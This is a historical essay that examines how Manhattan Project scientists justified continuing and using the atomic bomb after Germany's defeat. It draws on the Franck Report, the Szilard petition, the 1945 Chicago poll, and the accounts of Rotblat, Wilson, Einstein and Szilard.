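The Franck committee agreed that the United States could build more and better bombs than anyone else, but did not think this would prevent a sudden attack. A weaker enemy who feared being "outnumbered and outgunned" might strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and exploding them together. The committee therefore doubted the premise, on which Frisch and Peierls had relied in 1940, that having the bomb would protect a country from an enemy's bomb. Without an international agreement, the only protection it could see was to spread industry and city populations across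 the country. It estimated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles, so no area of that size should contain enough to make an attack worthwhile. The committee admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult.

The Franck Report argued that the chances of an international agreement depended mainly on trust. A country that secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. The report compared the bomb with poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used. Polls showed that Americans opposed using gas even to shorten the war. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of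 the United Nations and the American public.

The committee also addressed readers who thought an agreement was impossible. It argued that if an arms race was coming anyway, there was even more reason to delay it, because delay would lengthen the American lead. Other countries would enter the race reluctantly and "on the basis of guesswork" while they did not know that a bomb worked. Even a demonstration could therefore be a mistake, though the committee acknowledged that without one the public might not pay for further work, and that secrecy might itself arouse distrust.

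Germany's defeat had removed the original reason for the scientists' work on the bomb, and the Franck Report comes close to offering a new one, the threat from the next rival. Franck's committee hoped for an agreement with Russia, but if there was none, it wanted the United States to continue developing bombs and increase its lead.

The Franck Report suggested two kinds of control for an international agreement. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could separate enough material for bombs, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Or countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors tracked every pound of uranium. Either way, the committee insisted on enforcement, since no nation could stake its existence on another's signature.

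### Germany in the past tense

The Franck committee expected readers to ask why scientists who had started the project were now reluctant to use its product. It answered that "the compelling reason for creating this weapon with such speed" had been the fear that Germany could build one and would use it without moral restraint. It also described "constant apprehension" about German achievements until the last day of the European war. By June 1945 the members understood that Germany was apparently behind the United States in the field.

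This is good evidence of why the scientists joined, because it agrees with what Szilard, Frisch and Peierls wrote in 1939 and 1940. It is weaker evidence of how frightened they still were in the spring of 1945, because a lasting fear of Germany helped them explain why their attitude to the bomb had changed. If they did stay afraid until Germany surrendered, their fear lasted for five months after Bush and Groves had good reason not to be afraid.

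The Army's censors blotted out the next sentence. In 2014 Wellerstein found an original copy in the National Archives on which they had crossed the words out and typed over them with x's. In an update to *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein 2012), he reports that the scientists feared surprise use might cause other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany". He is unsure only of the word "nascent". The sentence contains no technical secret, but it raises a serious problem for the rival-threat justification. If Americans had built a bomb because they feared a ruthless government might have one, then a government that saw the United States as ruthless would have the same reason to build its own.

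### How the forecasts turned out

The committee made unusually specific predictions, and some were much better than others.

| Forecast in June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The arms race would begin in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration | Stalin made the Soviet bomb a high priority after Hiroshima |
| Other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima |
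| Others might draw even in eight to ten years if American work continued | In 1956 the Soviet stockpile was about a tenth of the American one |
| A bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence" | The first test, on 16 July 1945, was about that powerful |
| The United States could have a substantial stockpile in five to six years | It had a few hundred bombs by 1950 and 4,000 to 5,000 by 1956 |
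| The first bombs might not break Japan's will to resist | Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima |

The Franck Report's forecast of three or four years was its most accurate, and the most important to its argument against relying on secrecy. The committee expected Russian scientists to retrace American steps. It did not consider espionage, and the forecast was right partly because Klaus Fuchs, by then at Los Alamos, was giving Soviet agents details of the bomb. His spying also weakened the committee's case for delay, since Stalin did not have to guess about the bomb.

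The forecast that other countries would catch up with the United States was wrong in terms of warhead numbers. Von Hippel puts the American stockpile at more than 30,000 warheads in the mid-1960s and says the Soviet Union took two more decades to pass that level. The forecast looks more accurate for types of weapon, because both countries had tested hydrogen bombs by the end of 1955.

The error about explosive power shows how little even senior Met Lab scientists knew about other parts of the project. They assumed a bomb with 20 kilograms of material, of which 6%, or 1.2 kilograms, would split. Splitting a kilogram releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb produced a similar explosion from only six kilograms, because about a fifth of its material split. On 23 April, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) had already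 estimated 5,000 to 20,000 tons for the bombs then being built, and possibly 100,000 tons for later ones. The committee also expected the large stockpile to come from a new stage of production that would turn common thorium and uranium into explosive, but the United States built most of its bombs by expanding its existing methods.

Whether the bomb broke Japan's will is harder to judge, because the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan two days after Hiroshima and historians still dispute which event mattered more. The committee's doubts about this look too strong, but the surrender alone does not disprove them. No country has made the surprise nuclear attack that the committee feared an arms race would invite. Decades without one are some evidence that threats of retaliation work better than the committee expected, though they could also reflect luck.

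The committee's most doubtful claim is that trust could prevent an arms race. Von Hippel cites the historian David Holloway, who argues that the United States could have done nothing to dissuade Stalin from building a bomb. If Holloway is right, a demonstration on a barren island would not have prevented the race. Delaying the bomb's first use might still have slowed it, since Stalin had not given the work high priority before Hiroshima.

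### The scientific panel's reply

The Interim Committee's scientific panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. Compton had raised the idea of a demonstration at a meeting on 31 May, and the panel had to say whether it could devise one likely to end the war.

In the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They favoured such use because it could save American lives in the war with Japan, and because some of their colleagues believed that it would improve international prospects. They described these colleagues as more concerned with preventing war than with eliminating one particular weapon, and said that their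 own views were closer to these than to those of the scientists who wanted a demonstration.

The panel advised the government to tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, about the bomb before using it, and to ask how they could all cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee kept to its plan for an attack without warning. According to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the committee decided only that Truman should mention a new kind of weapon when he met the Allied leaders at Potsdam in July.

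Compton gave similar reasons in his cover note to the Franck Report. He criticised the report for ignoring the lives that the bomb would probably save, and the danger that, if the bomb were not used in this war, the world would have "no adequate warning" of what another war would be like.

Franck's committee expected other governments to conclude from Hiroshima that they needed bombs, while the panel leaned towards the view that the horror would make them avoid war. Both were partly right, since an arms race followed and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The panel gave no argument for its view. It had a stronger case for doubting that a demonstration would end the war, because nobody could promise that Japan's military leaders would surrender after watching an explosion on an empty island. Franck's committee had not promised this either, and had proposed the demonstration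 mainly to build trust for an agreement.

The panel did not mention Germany. By June 1945 the argument for using the bomb rested on saving American lives and on the peace that would follow, but the project had not been started for either reason. The four scientists ended by saying that they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social or military problems. That was reasonable, but they had already given a political and military recommendation.

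### The two versions of the petition

Szilard had signed the Franck Report, but he also wanted the scientists to take a stand on moral grounds. In early July he circulated a first version of his petition at the Met Lab and sent it to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) admitted that the petition had little chance of changing events. He thought scientists should speak up anyway, since many of them blamed ordinary Germans for staying silent under the Nazis, when those Germans would have risked far more by protesting. He also believed that only the people who had worked on atomic power knew enough to form an opinion, whereas the panel had given such knowledge little weight.

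In the 3 July text of *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard (1945) called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He compared the American bombing of Japanese cities with the German bombing of England, which Americans had condemned. He asked the President to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". If Japan rejected publicly announced terms, he wrote, the United States would have to re-examine its position.

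Szilard rewrote the petition to win more support. The final text of 17 July, which 70 people at the Met Lab signed, omitted the sentence about annihilating cities and the comparison with German bombing. The 3 July version had said only that the danger of atomic attack was now averted, while the final text named "the defeat of Germany" as the reason. Szilard also added an argument from the Franck Report, warning that cities everywhere would be in constant danger if rival powers had uncontrolled atomic weapons after the war. He wrote that the United States' lead gave it a special duty to prevent this and a duty of restraint.

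The biggest change was that Szilard and his co-signers now asked the President not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

The final Szilard petition did not rule out destroying a Japanese city. The signers accepted that if Japan refused to surrender, the United States might "in certain circumstances" have to use the bomb. They did not ask Truman to tell Japan that the bomb existed, to demonstrate it, or to choose a target away from civilians. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam, which Japan did not accept. Truman could have argued that this met the petition's request for detailed public terms, but a signer could have replied that the terms were not detailed enough because they left out the future of the Emperor.

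Eighteen other scientists signed a version dated 13 July with different conditions, which would have required a convincing warning about a new weapon and shared responsibility with the Allies. At Oak Ridge, Howard Gest, a young member of the chemistry division, signed a text that asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest counts about 150 signatures on all versions. Another group at Oak Ridge drafted a counter-petition arguing that the country should use the bomb at once if it could save even a handful of American lives.

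None of these groups proposed to stop making bombs. Szilard and his co-signers treated the original decision as justified, because until recently the only defence against an atomic attack might have been "a counterattack by the same means". They disputed the limit premise. A weapon they had made to counter Germany was about to be used for another purpose, and they could not prevent it. Neither document is evidence that its signers thought, when they signed it, that they should never have built the bomb.

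### What officials did with the documents

Franck took his report to Washington on 12 June, hoping to give it to Stimson. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that an aide falsely told him Stimson was away, while von Hippel writes that Stimson was out of town. Either way, Franck left the report with an assistant, and it is not clear that Stimson ever read it. Rabinowitch later recalled feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall", because scientists could write to Washington or go there but never got a reaction. Franck had submitted his views in writing four days before the panel gave its advice, but nobody in authority answered him.

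Before the petition reached Groves, he had begun looking for ways to deal with Szilard. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, reports that Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser on 4 July for advice on countering Szilard and his colleagues, and that the FBI was already following Szilard.

Szilard wanted the petition to go straight to Truman, but colleagues pressed him to use official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District, and Nichols sent it to Groves on 25 July. Nichols recommended forwarding the papers to the President, mainly to help keep the scientists' political activities within "proper channels". He also claimed that, taken together, the papers supported the plans for using the bomb. Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, and they went into a secret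 file.

In May 1946 Captain Gordon Arneson, who had kept records for the Interim Committee, explained that the petition had not been forwarded to the President because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Committee's scientific panel, and the President was abroad. The second reason is weak, since three of the panel's four members did not work at the Met Lab, and the panel had already rejected the demonstration that many scientists wanted. Two lists in the same file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials made the lists to retaliate against the signers.

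After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. The Army at first agreed that it was no longer secret, then changed its mind. An officer explained that Groves probably worried that readers would conclude there had been dissent, which might have slowed the work. Szilard complained to the chancellor of the University of Chicago that the Army now defined "secret" to include information that might damage the prestige of a government activity. In a 1947 *Harper's Magazine* article defending the decision to use the bomb, Stimson quoted the scientific panel but did not mention the petition. According to Gest, the government declassified it only in 1958, and the full text appeared in a book in 1963.

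The Franck Report became public much sooner. Rabinowitch asked for its release in January 1946, during the scientists' campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. In February the Army gave him eight changes to make. Where the report said the bomb was a "million" times more destructive than a rocket, the censors changed the figure to a "thousand", probably because the larger one hinted at the hydrogen bomb. They removed references to thorium and also cut political passages with no technical content, including a warning that surprise use might destroy all chances of an agreement. Wellerstein found other differences that were not on the Army's list but could not tell who had made them.

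The censored report appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 1 May 1946, and Bunk's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* notes that the broadcaster Raymond Swing discussed it on national radio. Some of the changes made the committee look more far-sighted than it had been. The edited text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), describes a bomb of 20,000 tons as possible "at present" instead of in ten years, and it omits the doubt about whether the first bombs would break Japan's resistance. Anyone judging the committee's forecasts therefore needs the original.

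## The Chicago poll and the scientists who stayed or left

Seven people wrote the Franck Report, and 70 at the Met Lab signed Szilard's final petition. Most of the project's scientists wrote and signed nothing, so historians have to work out what they thought from a poll at the Met Lab, from the signatures that petitioners collected before the Army stopped them, and from what people did once Germany was no longer a threat, when hardly anyone left the project.

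### The poll

In July 1945 Arthur Compton asked the chemist Farrington Daniels, who by then directed the Met Lab, to poll its scientists on how the United States should use the bomb. Daniels described the procedure in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945). He took extracts from Compton's letter, marked secret, to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of the people in their groups. Each voter chose the option closest to his own view and put its number in an envelope. Daniels did not poll the Patent Division or the Argonne Laboratory. About two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted, 150 people in all.

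| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a quick surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Hold an experimental demonstration in America, with Japanese representatives watching, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
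| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Atomic Archive's transcription of the memorandum dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Other accounts give 12 July, which was a Thursday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, also places the poll before the first bomb test on 16 July. The vote was therefore almost certainly on 12 July, when the voters did not yet know that the bomb would work and Szilard was still rewriting his petition.

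The 150 votes can support very different claims. Of the voters, 131, or 87%, chose an option that allowed for full military use, either at once or after a demonstration. But 124 of the 150, or 83%, chose some kind of demonstration over immediate use. Including the three who wanted no use at all, 85% voted against immediate use.

Colonel Nichols relied on this poll when he told Groves that the scientists supported the existing plans. In his memoirs he added the 15% who wanted immediate use to the 46% who wanted a military demonstration in Japan, and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". Gest calls Nichols's report inaccurate and prefers *U.S. News & World Report*'s 1960 reading. The magazine combined the 46% with the 26% who wanted a demonstration in America, and found that 72% wanted Japan to see the bomb and have another chance to surrender first.

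Both sums are right, and the disagreement is over what the 69 people who chose a "military demonstration in Japan" had in mind. Because the next option on the ballot was an "experimental" demonstration, "military" may have meant dropping the bomb on a real target, such as a naval base. But the demonstration was to come before "full use", so these voters may have wanted something much less than destroying a city, and some could have pictured an explosion over open country. An official could even have argued in August that Hiroshima was the demonstration and that Japan then had three days to surrender before Nagasaki.

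Compton took the vote as support for using the bomb. When Washington asked for his opinion on 23 July, he replied that he voted with the majority, and that the bomb should be used but "no more drastically than needed to bring surrender". The Interim Committee's plan to attack without warning comes closest to the ballot option that 23 people chose. The clearer result is that 108 of the 150 people polled wanted Japan to have a new chance to surrender before full use, and only 19 opposed any military use.

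Daniels did not ask why people had joined the project or whether the work should have continued after Germany's defeat. All five options assumed that the United States had the bomb or soon would, and even the three people who wanted to keep it out of the war chose an option that referred to its continued development. Nobody had polled the same people in 1943, so the results cannot show how many had changed their minds.

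### The signatures

The petitions suggest stronger opposition than the poll. According to its text, 59 people at the Met Lab signed Szilard's first version, which asked the President to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. About a week later, only 19 voters in the poll opposed any military use. The two figures are compatible because a signer could object to using the bomb in July but accept it later if Japan rejected fair terms, and the poll's demonstration options allowed for that view. The petitions also reached people Daniels did not. The signers of Szilard's final version included a physicist at Argonne, research assistants, a technician and a woman employed as a "computer", someone who did calculations by hand.

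Researchers disagree slightly about how many people signed. Gest counts about 150, including 67 on the final Met Lab version and at least 67 on the Oak Ridge text. Gene Dannen lists 70 names for the Met Lab version. The counts vary because Szilard's helpers circulated several typed copies, some unsigned and others with signatures on separate pages. A 1984 book gives 88 signatures for Oak Ridge, but Gest could find only 67.

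The totals are a poor guide to how many scientists would have signed if they had been free to. The Nuclear Museum reports that many people at Oak Ridge were willing to sign the petition before the military authorities stopped its circulation. By one account that Gest repeats, a colonel shouted at Eugene Wigner, who had brought it from Chicago, and the authorities objected that it hinted the bomb was almost ready. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating it. The chemist Lilli Hornig, who worked there, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but believed the military had already decided to use the bomb whatever anyone said.

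Even at the Met Lab, more people opposed a surprise attack than signed the final petition. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed it. Franck, Rabinowitch and Seaborg did not, although they had argued in writing against an unannounced attack five weeks earlier. They may have disliked the wording, or thought they had already made their views clear.

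Signing the petition carried some risk. Two lists rank the signers by importance, and Dannen thinks that officials drew up one in late 1945 and the other in late 1946. The petition could no longer affect the war by then, which supports his view that officials wanted the lists for retaliation. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, prints a November 1946 letter in which Groves told the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission that he had cleared some people despite doubts about their loyalty, and saw no reason why the Commission could not now remove them. Groves gave no names, but Wellerstein guesses that he meant people like Szilard.

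The lists are good evidence that officials kept track of the signers, but the departure dates on them are weak evidence of punishment, because most wartime staff left in those years anyway. The scientists who signed in July 1945 did not know about the lists, though some would have expected something of the kind.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had worked out in early 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible. That August he asked his old professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on one. Wertenstein said he would not do so himself, but that Rotblat must follow his own conscience. Rotblat returned to Liverpool days before Germany invaded Poland. After seeing how fast his country fell, he proposed the work to James Chadwick, the head of his laboratory. Like Frisch and Peierls, he wanted the bomb as a deterrent. He reached Los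 Alamos in early 1944 as part of Chadwick's British team. Groves had made an exception to admit him, because he had refused to become a British citizen, planning to return to Poland after the war.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, Rotblat describes how he came to abandon this reason. In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was staying, and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that this purpose betrayed them. He also talked with Niels Bohr, who came to his room each morning to hear the BBC news and sometimes stayed to discuss the arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat could see how much money and labour the Americans needed, and he reasoned that if they were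 taking so long, the Germans could not be ahead. In 1942 Harold Urey had drawn the opposite conclusion from the American timetable.

In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989, Rotblat said the decisive news came in October 1944, when Chadwick, who had moved to Washington, visited and told him that according to intelligence reports the Germans were not working on a bomb. Few scientists at Los Alamos had a source like this. On an earlier visit, Chadwick had described strange German constructions on the coast of Normandy and Belgium that some people feared were for firing radioactive material at London. Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make enough of it to do serious harm.

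Rotblat told Chadwick that he wanted to leave. Chadwick disagreed and warned that it would cause trouble with the Americans. The head of security at Los Alamos, Captain Peer de Silva, then produced a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to return to Britain, fly to Soviet-occupied Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. The charge rested on his visits to a young woman in Santa Fe. Rotblat said he had been helping her through a difficult time, with Chadwick's permission. The agents had recorded dates and places that he could prove were wrong, and de Silva accepted that the file was worthless. But he made Rotblat agree to tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left behind in Warsaw. His colleagues gave him a farewell party. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and a box containing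 his research notes and letters disappeared on the way to New York. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* adds that in March 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered Tola in the Belzec extermination camp.

The condition of silence also kept strong evidence from the other scientists, which de Silva may not have intended. If they had known that a physicist left because Germany had no bomb, they would have had good reason to believe it had none. Instead, they heard that he was worried about his wife, which was also true.

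### Checking Rotblat's account

Rotblat first told this story in public forty years later, and parts of it changed in later tellings. In his 1985 account, Groves called subduing the Soviets the real purpose of the bomb, though Rotblat warned that he might not have the exact words. In his 1989 account, it was only "one purpose". In the National Security Archive's 1998 *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he mentioned neither Groves's remark nor the talks with Bohr. He said there that he had realised soon after arriving that his fear was groundless, but kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut.

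Groves's later testimony makes the remark believable. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, he said that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. This is limited support for Rotblat, because Groves could have meant only that he kept the project's secrets from Russia, not that he was building a weapon to subdue it. The testimony was also public long before 1985, so it could have coloured what Rotblat remembered. The dates support Rotblat better. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris, who wrote a biography of Groves, found that Groves was at Los Alamos on 1–3 March and 25–29 March 1944. Wellerstein thinks the remark plausible but a little "too perfect".

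Norris also points out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner, which makes the news about Germany a better explanation for his departure than the shock about the Soviets. By Rotblat's own accounts, he asked to leave only after hearing from Chadwick. Sherwin was surprised that Rotblat dated this news to October, because the Alsos Mission did not read the Strasbourg papers until December, but Rotblat was certain of the date. Two months is a reasonable time for his request, the investigation of the file and the journey to the coast. British scientists had also been less alarmed about Germany than the Americans since 1942, so Chadwick could have heard good news early.

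Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown offers a different explanation, which Wellerstein summarises. Groves was angry that French scientists working on the project in Canada wanted to visit Joliot, a known Communist, in liberated Paris. Chadwick had an interest in calming the Americans by removing the non-British members of his team, and Brown argues that Chadwick pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had warned readers in 1985 that he was leaving out "extraneous personal elements" that might still be important.

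The two accounts can be reconciled. Wellerstein dates the French dispute to December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October, the dispute cannot have caused his request, though it may be why Chadwick stopped resisting it. If Rotblat misremembered the date, Brown's explanation becomes more likely. Either way, Rotblat did not become an activist at once, and after the war he kept teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on British atomic weapons.

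### The reasons for staying

The Nuclear Museum calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. He asked why nobody else had done the same, since many of his colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. People wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and meant to join the argument about using the bomb only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Some agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. By his account, all of these were a minority with a social conscience, while most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

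Rotblat's evidence on this point is limited. After he asked to leave, he could not discuss the question with anyone, so he relied on conversations from before then and from long afterwards. Having left, he also had some reason to think poorly of those who stayed. Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) gives the same three reasons but takes them from Rotblat, so it is not independent evidence.

Evidence from 1945 supports part of Rotblat's list of reasons why scientists stayed. The counter-petition at Oak Ridge was based on saving American lives, and the Army's lists of petition signers show that scientists had some reason to fear for their careers. Rotblat's claim that most scientists did not care is harder to accept, at least for the Met Lab, where a large majority of those who voted in the poll wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb.

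The argument about American lives also differs from the other reasons because it offers a new justification. Japan was still fighting, and a scientist could sincerely believe that the bomb would shorten the war. But Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, writes that it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make atomic bombs, so scientists could not justify their work by the fear that Japan would build one first. A scientist who stayed to save American lives had replaced that justification with the ordinary wartime argument for any weapon, and the bomb was now meant for use rather than deterrence.

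### Robert Wilson's meeting

At least one group at Los Alamos discussed whether to stop. Robert Wilson, a pacifist before the war, led the research division there. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, which Owen Gingerich recorded in 1982, he described putting up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" ("gadget" was the laboratory's word for the bomb). He borrowed the title from the solemn academic talks once held at Princeton, where his group had come from. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

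At some point between January and April 1945, about twenty people met at the site and asked why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer came and, in Wilson's words, "dominated the meeting". He pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and asked whether they should do so without knowing about the bomb. The group suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it dramatically. They agreed that they should build and demonstrate it so that governments could plan the peace knowing about it.

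This was a serious argument, close to ones that Bohr and Compton made. But it justified a demonstration, not an attack on a city, and the scientists at the meeting could not choose between them. It also came with a deadline, and the work continued after that deadline passed. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April and delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, but the first test did not take place until 16 July. Wilson himself called the group's conclusion a "rationalization", although he may have come to that view only later.

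*Co-operation or Chaos?*, an article Wilson wrote within months of the war's end, provides a check on his memory. The *New Zealand Listener* reprinted it in March 1946. In it he recalled that scientists at Los Alamos had begun to organise before the test, "at first a handful, then 50, and finally about 500", which fits a small early meeting. He also wrote that they had hoped to make nuclear energy a reality at a time when it could be a force for peace and collaboration between nations, which sounds like the argument about the United Nations. He described the purpose of the work as freeing the world from the fear of aggressive nations, a broader aim than stopping a German bomb.

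But he did not mention that anyone had asked whether to stop. He may have left it out because he was campaigning for international control, and admitting that the scientists had doubted their work and carried on would not have helped. The question may also have been less pointed in 1945 than he later remembered, one of several the group discussed in an evening. The 1946 article makes it likely that the meeting happened and that the United Nations came up, but the claim that they debated stopping rests mainly on his memory in 1982.

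By 1946, Wilson wrote, more than 90% of the scientific staff who had developed the bomb belonged to the new associations, and they agreed unanimously that the world needed international control. Far fewer had ever signed a petition. But by 1946 everyone knew about the bomb, and scientists no longer risked slowing the war by speaking. Their support for international control does not show that they regretted building the bomb.

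### How the work outlived its reason

Byers finds it remarkable that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, and points to the pace of the work. Los Alamos was racing to assemble the bombs, while the Met Lab had solved most of its main problems and its staff had time to talk. Most of the dissent did come from the scientists with the most time to think, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The Met Lab also had Franck and Szilard, and at Los Alamos Oppenheimer kept the petition from circulating and steered the one discussion that Wilson describes.

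Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young theoretical physicist, is the clearest first-hand example. Byers reports that when a BBC interviewer asked him late in life how he felt about his part in the project, he replied rather ruefully that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. He was recalling events from decades earlier, but he had no obvious motive to invent an answer that made him look thoughtless. If others were like him, they carried on after Germany's defeat without reconsidering whether to stay. This differs from the reasons Rotblat collected, which people give when asked why they stayed.

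Workers had joined the project one at a time, each with a reason, but nothing in its routine required them to ask later whether that reason still applied. Staying may also have been easier because, by 1945, a scientist could see that the bomb would be finished whether he left or not. If he left, he would lose his place in the most exciting physics of his life and change nothing. Rotblat's colleagues do not seem to have given him this reason, but it follows from the size of the project.

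The people in charge had even less reason to stop, because they had never planned to use the bomb only against Germany. Byers cites the minutes of a May 1943 meeting of the committee that oversaw the project, where the general view was that the best first target would be a concentration of Japanese ships. If the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it. On 27 March 1945, six weeks before Germany surrendered, the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard no rumours of it, and that drawing back would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised, urged or even permitted the work. They agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead.

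## Memoirs, letters and interviews after the war

After Hiroshima the scientists had to explain in public why they had built the atomic bomb, and some kept explaining for the rest of their lives. Some held that the German threat had justified the work throughout, while others thought it had justified starting but not continuing. Still others gave different reasons, such as ending the war with Japan, saving lives, or discovery itself, and a few regretted their part.

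The same person could hold one view about building the bomb and another about using it. Several people also changed their answers over the years or from one audience to the next, so it matters when and to whom each statement was made.

### Einstein's regret and his excuse

Albert Einstein is the most famous of those who expressed regret, although he never worked on the Manhattan Project. Silver, writing for the military-affairs website 19FortyFive, dates Einstein's best-known remark to 1947, when he told *Newsweek* that had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". He was admitting that the threat premise had proved false, but it could still have been reasonable in 1939, when he could not have known that Germany would fail. He gave no other reason for his letter to Roosevelt, so he had no defense of it left once the German bomb turned out not to exist.

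Einstein went further in 1954, the year before he died, when the chemist and peace campaigner Linus Pauling visited him in Princeton. Pauling made a note outside the house and later copied it into his diary. According to the Israeli website Madan, Einstein told Pauling that he had made "one great mistake" in his life, when he signed the letter recommending that atom bombs be made, but that there was "some justification", the danger that the Germans would make them. The Jerusalem Post's *How Dr. Einstein learned to stop worrying and love the bomb* also quotes the words about the mistake. Those words alone amount to a full confession, but the justification he added is the same one he had given *Newsweek*.

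Pauling wrote his note within minutes of the conversation, so it is good evidence of what Einstein said that day. But Einstein did not recommend making bombs in his 1939 letter to Roosevelt, so the note is poor evidence of what he had done then. By 1954 Einstein, or Pauling in writing down his words, was describing the letter in terms of what it had led to.

The origin of a third remark is unclear. The Rumpus' *Why We Created the Atomic Bomb* (2010) quotes Einstein as saying, at some unstated time later in life, that he would not have helped to open "this Pandora's box" had he known the fear was unjustified, because his distrust of governments "was not limited to Germany". If he did say this, it would cast doubt on the limit premise, since it would mean he had never trusted the American government with the bomb either. But a quotation with no date or occasion is weak evidence, particularly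 for Einstein, to whom people have attributed remarks he never made. Today in Science History, for example, lists as false the popular line in which he wishes he had become a watchmaker.

Einstein regretted the result, and Time's *The Year of Dr. Einstein* reports that he apologised in tears to the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa. He may have had less to apologise for than he thought. WISE International's *Albert Einstein on nuclear weapons* quotes Wellerstein's view that the American uranium committee might have started without Einstein's letter, and that the decisive push came from Britain, where a government committee had concluded that a bomb was practical. That committee grew out of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. If Wellerstein is right, Einstein had weak grounds for believing he had contributed to the bomb, and he blamed himself for a result that other people's work produced.

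### Szilard's reasons for starting

Leo Szilard talked about the bomb at length in 1960. *U.S. News & World Report* published an interview with him on 15 August, and around that time his wife, Gertrud Weiss Szilard, sometimes taped his conversations with visitors. She helped edit the transcripts, which appeared four years after his death as *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968).

On the tapes Szilard gave the same reason for starting that he had given in 1945. He had feared that the Germans would get ahead, and thought that only bombs "in readiness" could stop them from dropping theirs. By the spring of 1945 he had begun to question the purpose of the work, and with the war in Europe won "it was not clear what we were working for". He thought the German threat justified starting the work but not continuing it. Joseph Rotblat had already left Los Alamos for the same reason. Szilard stayed and tried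 to change what the government would do with the bomb.

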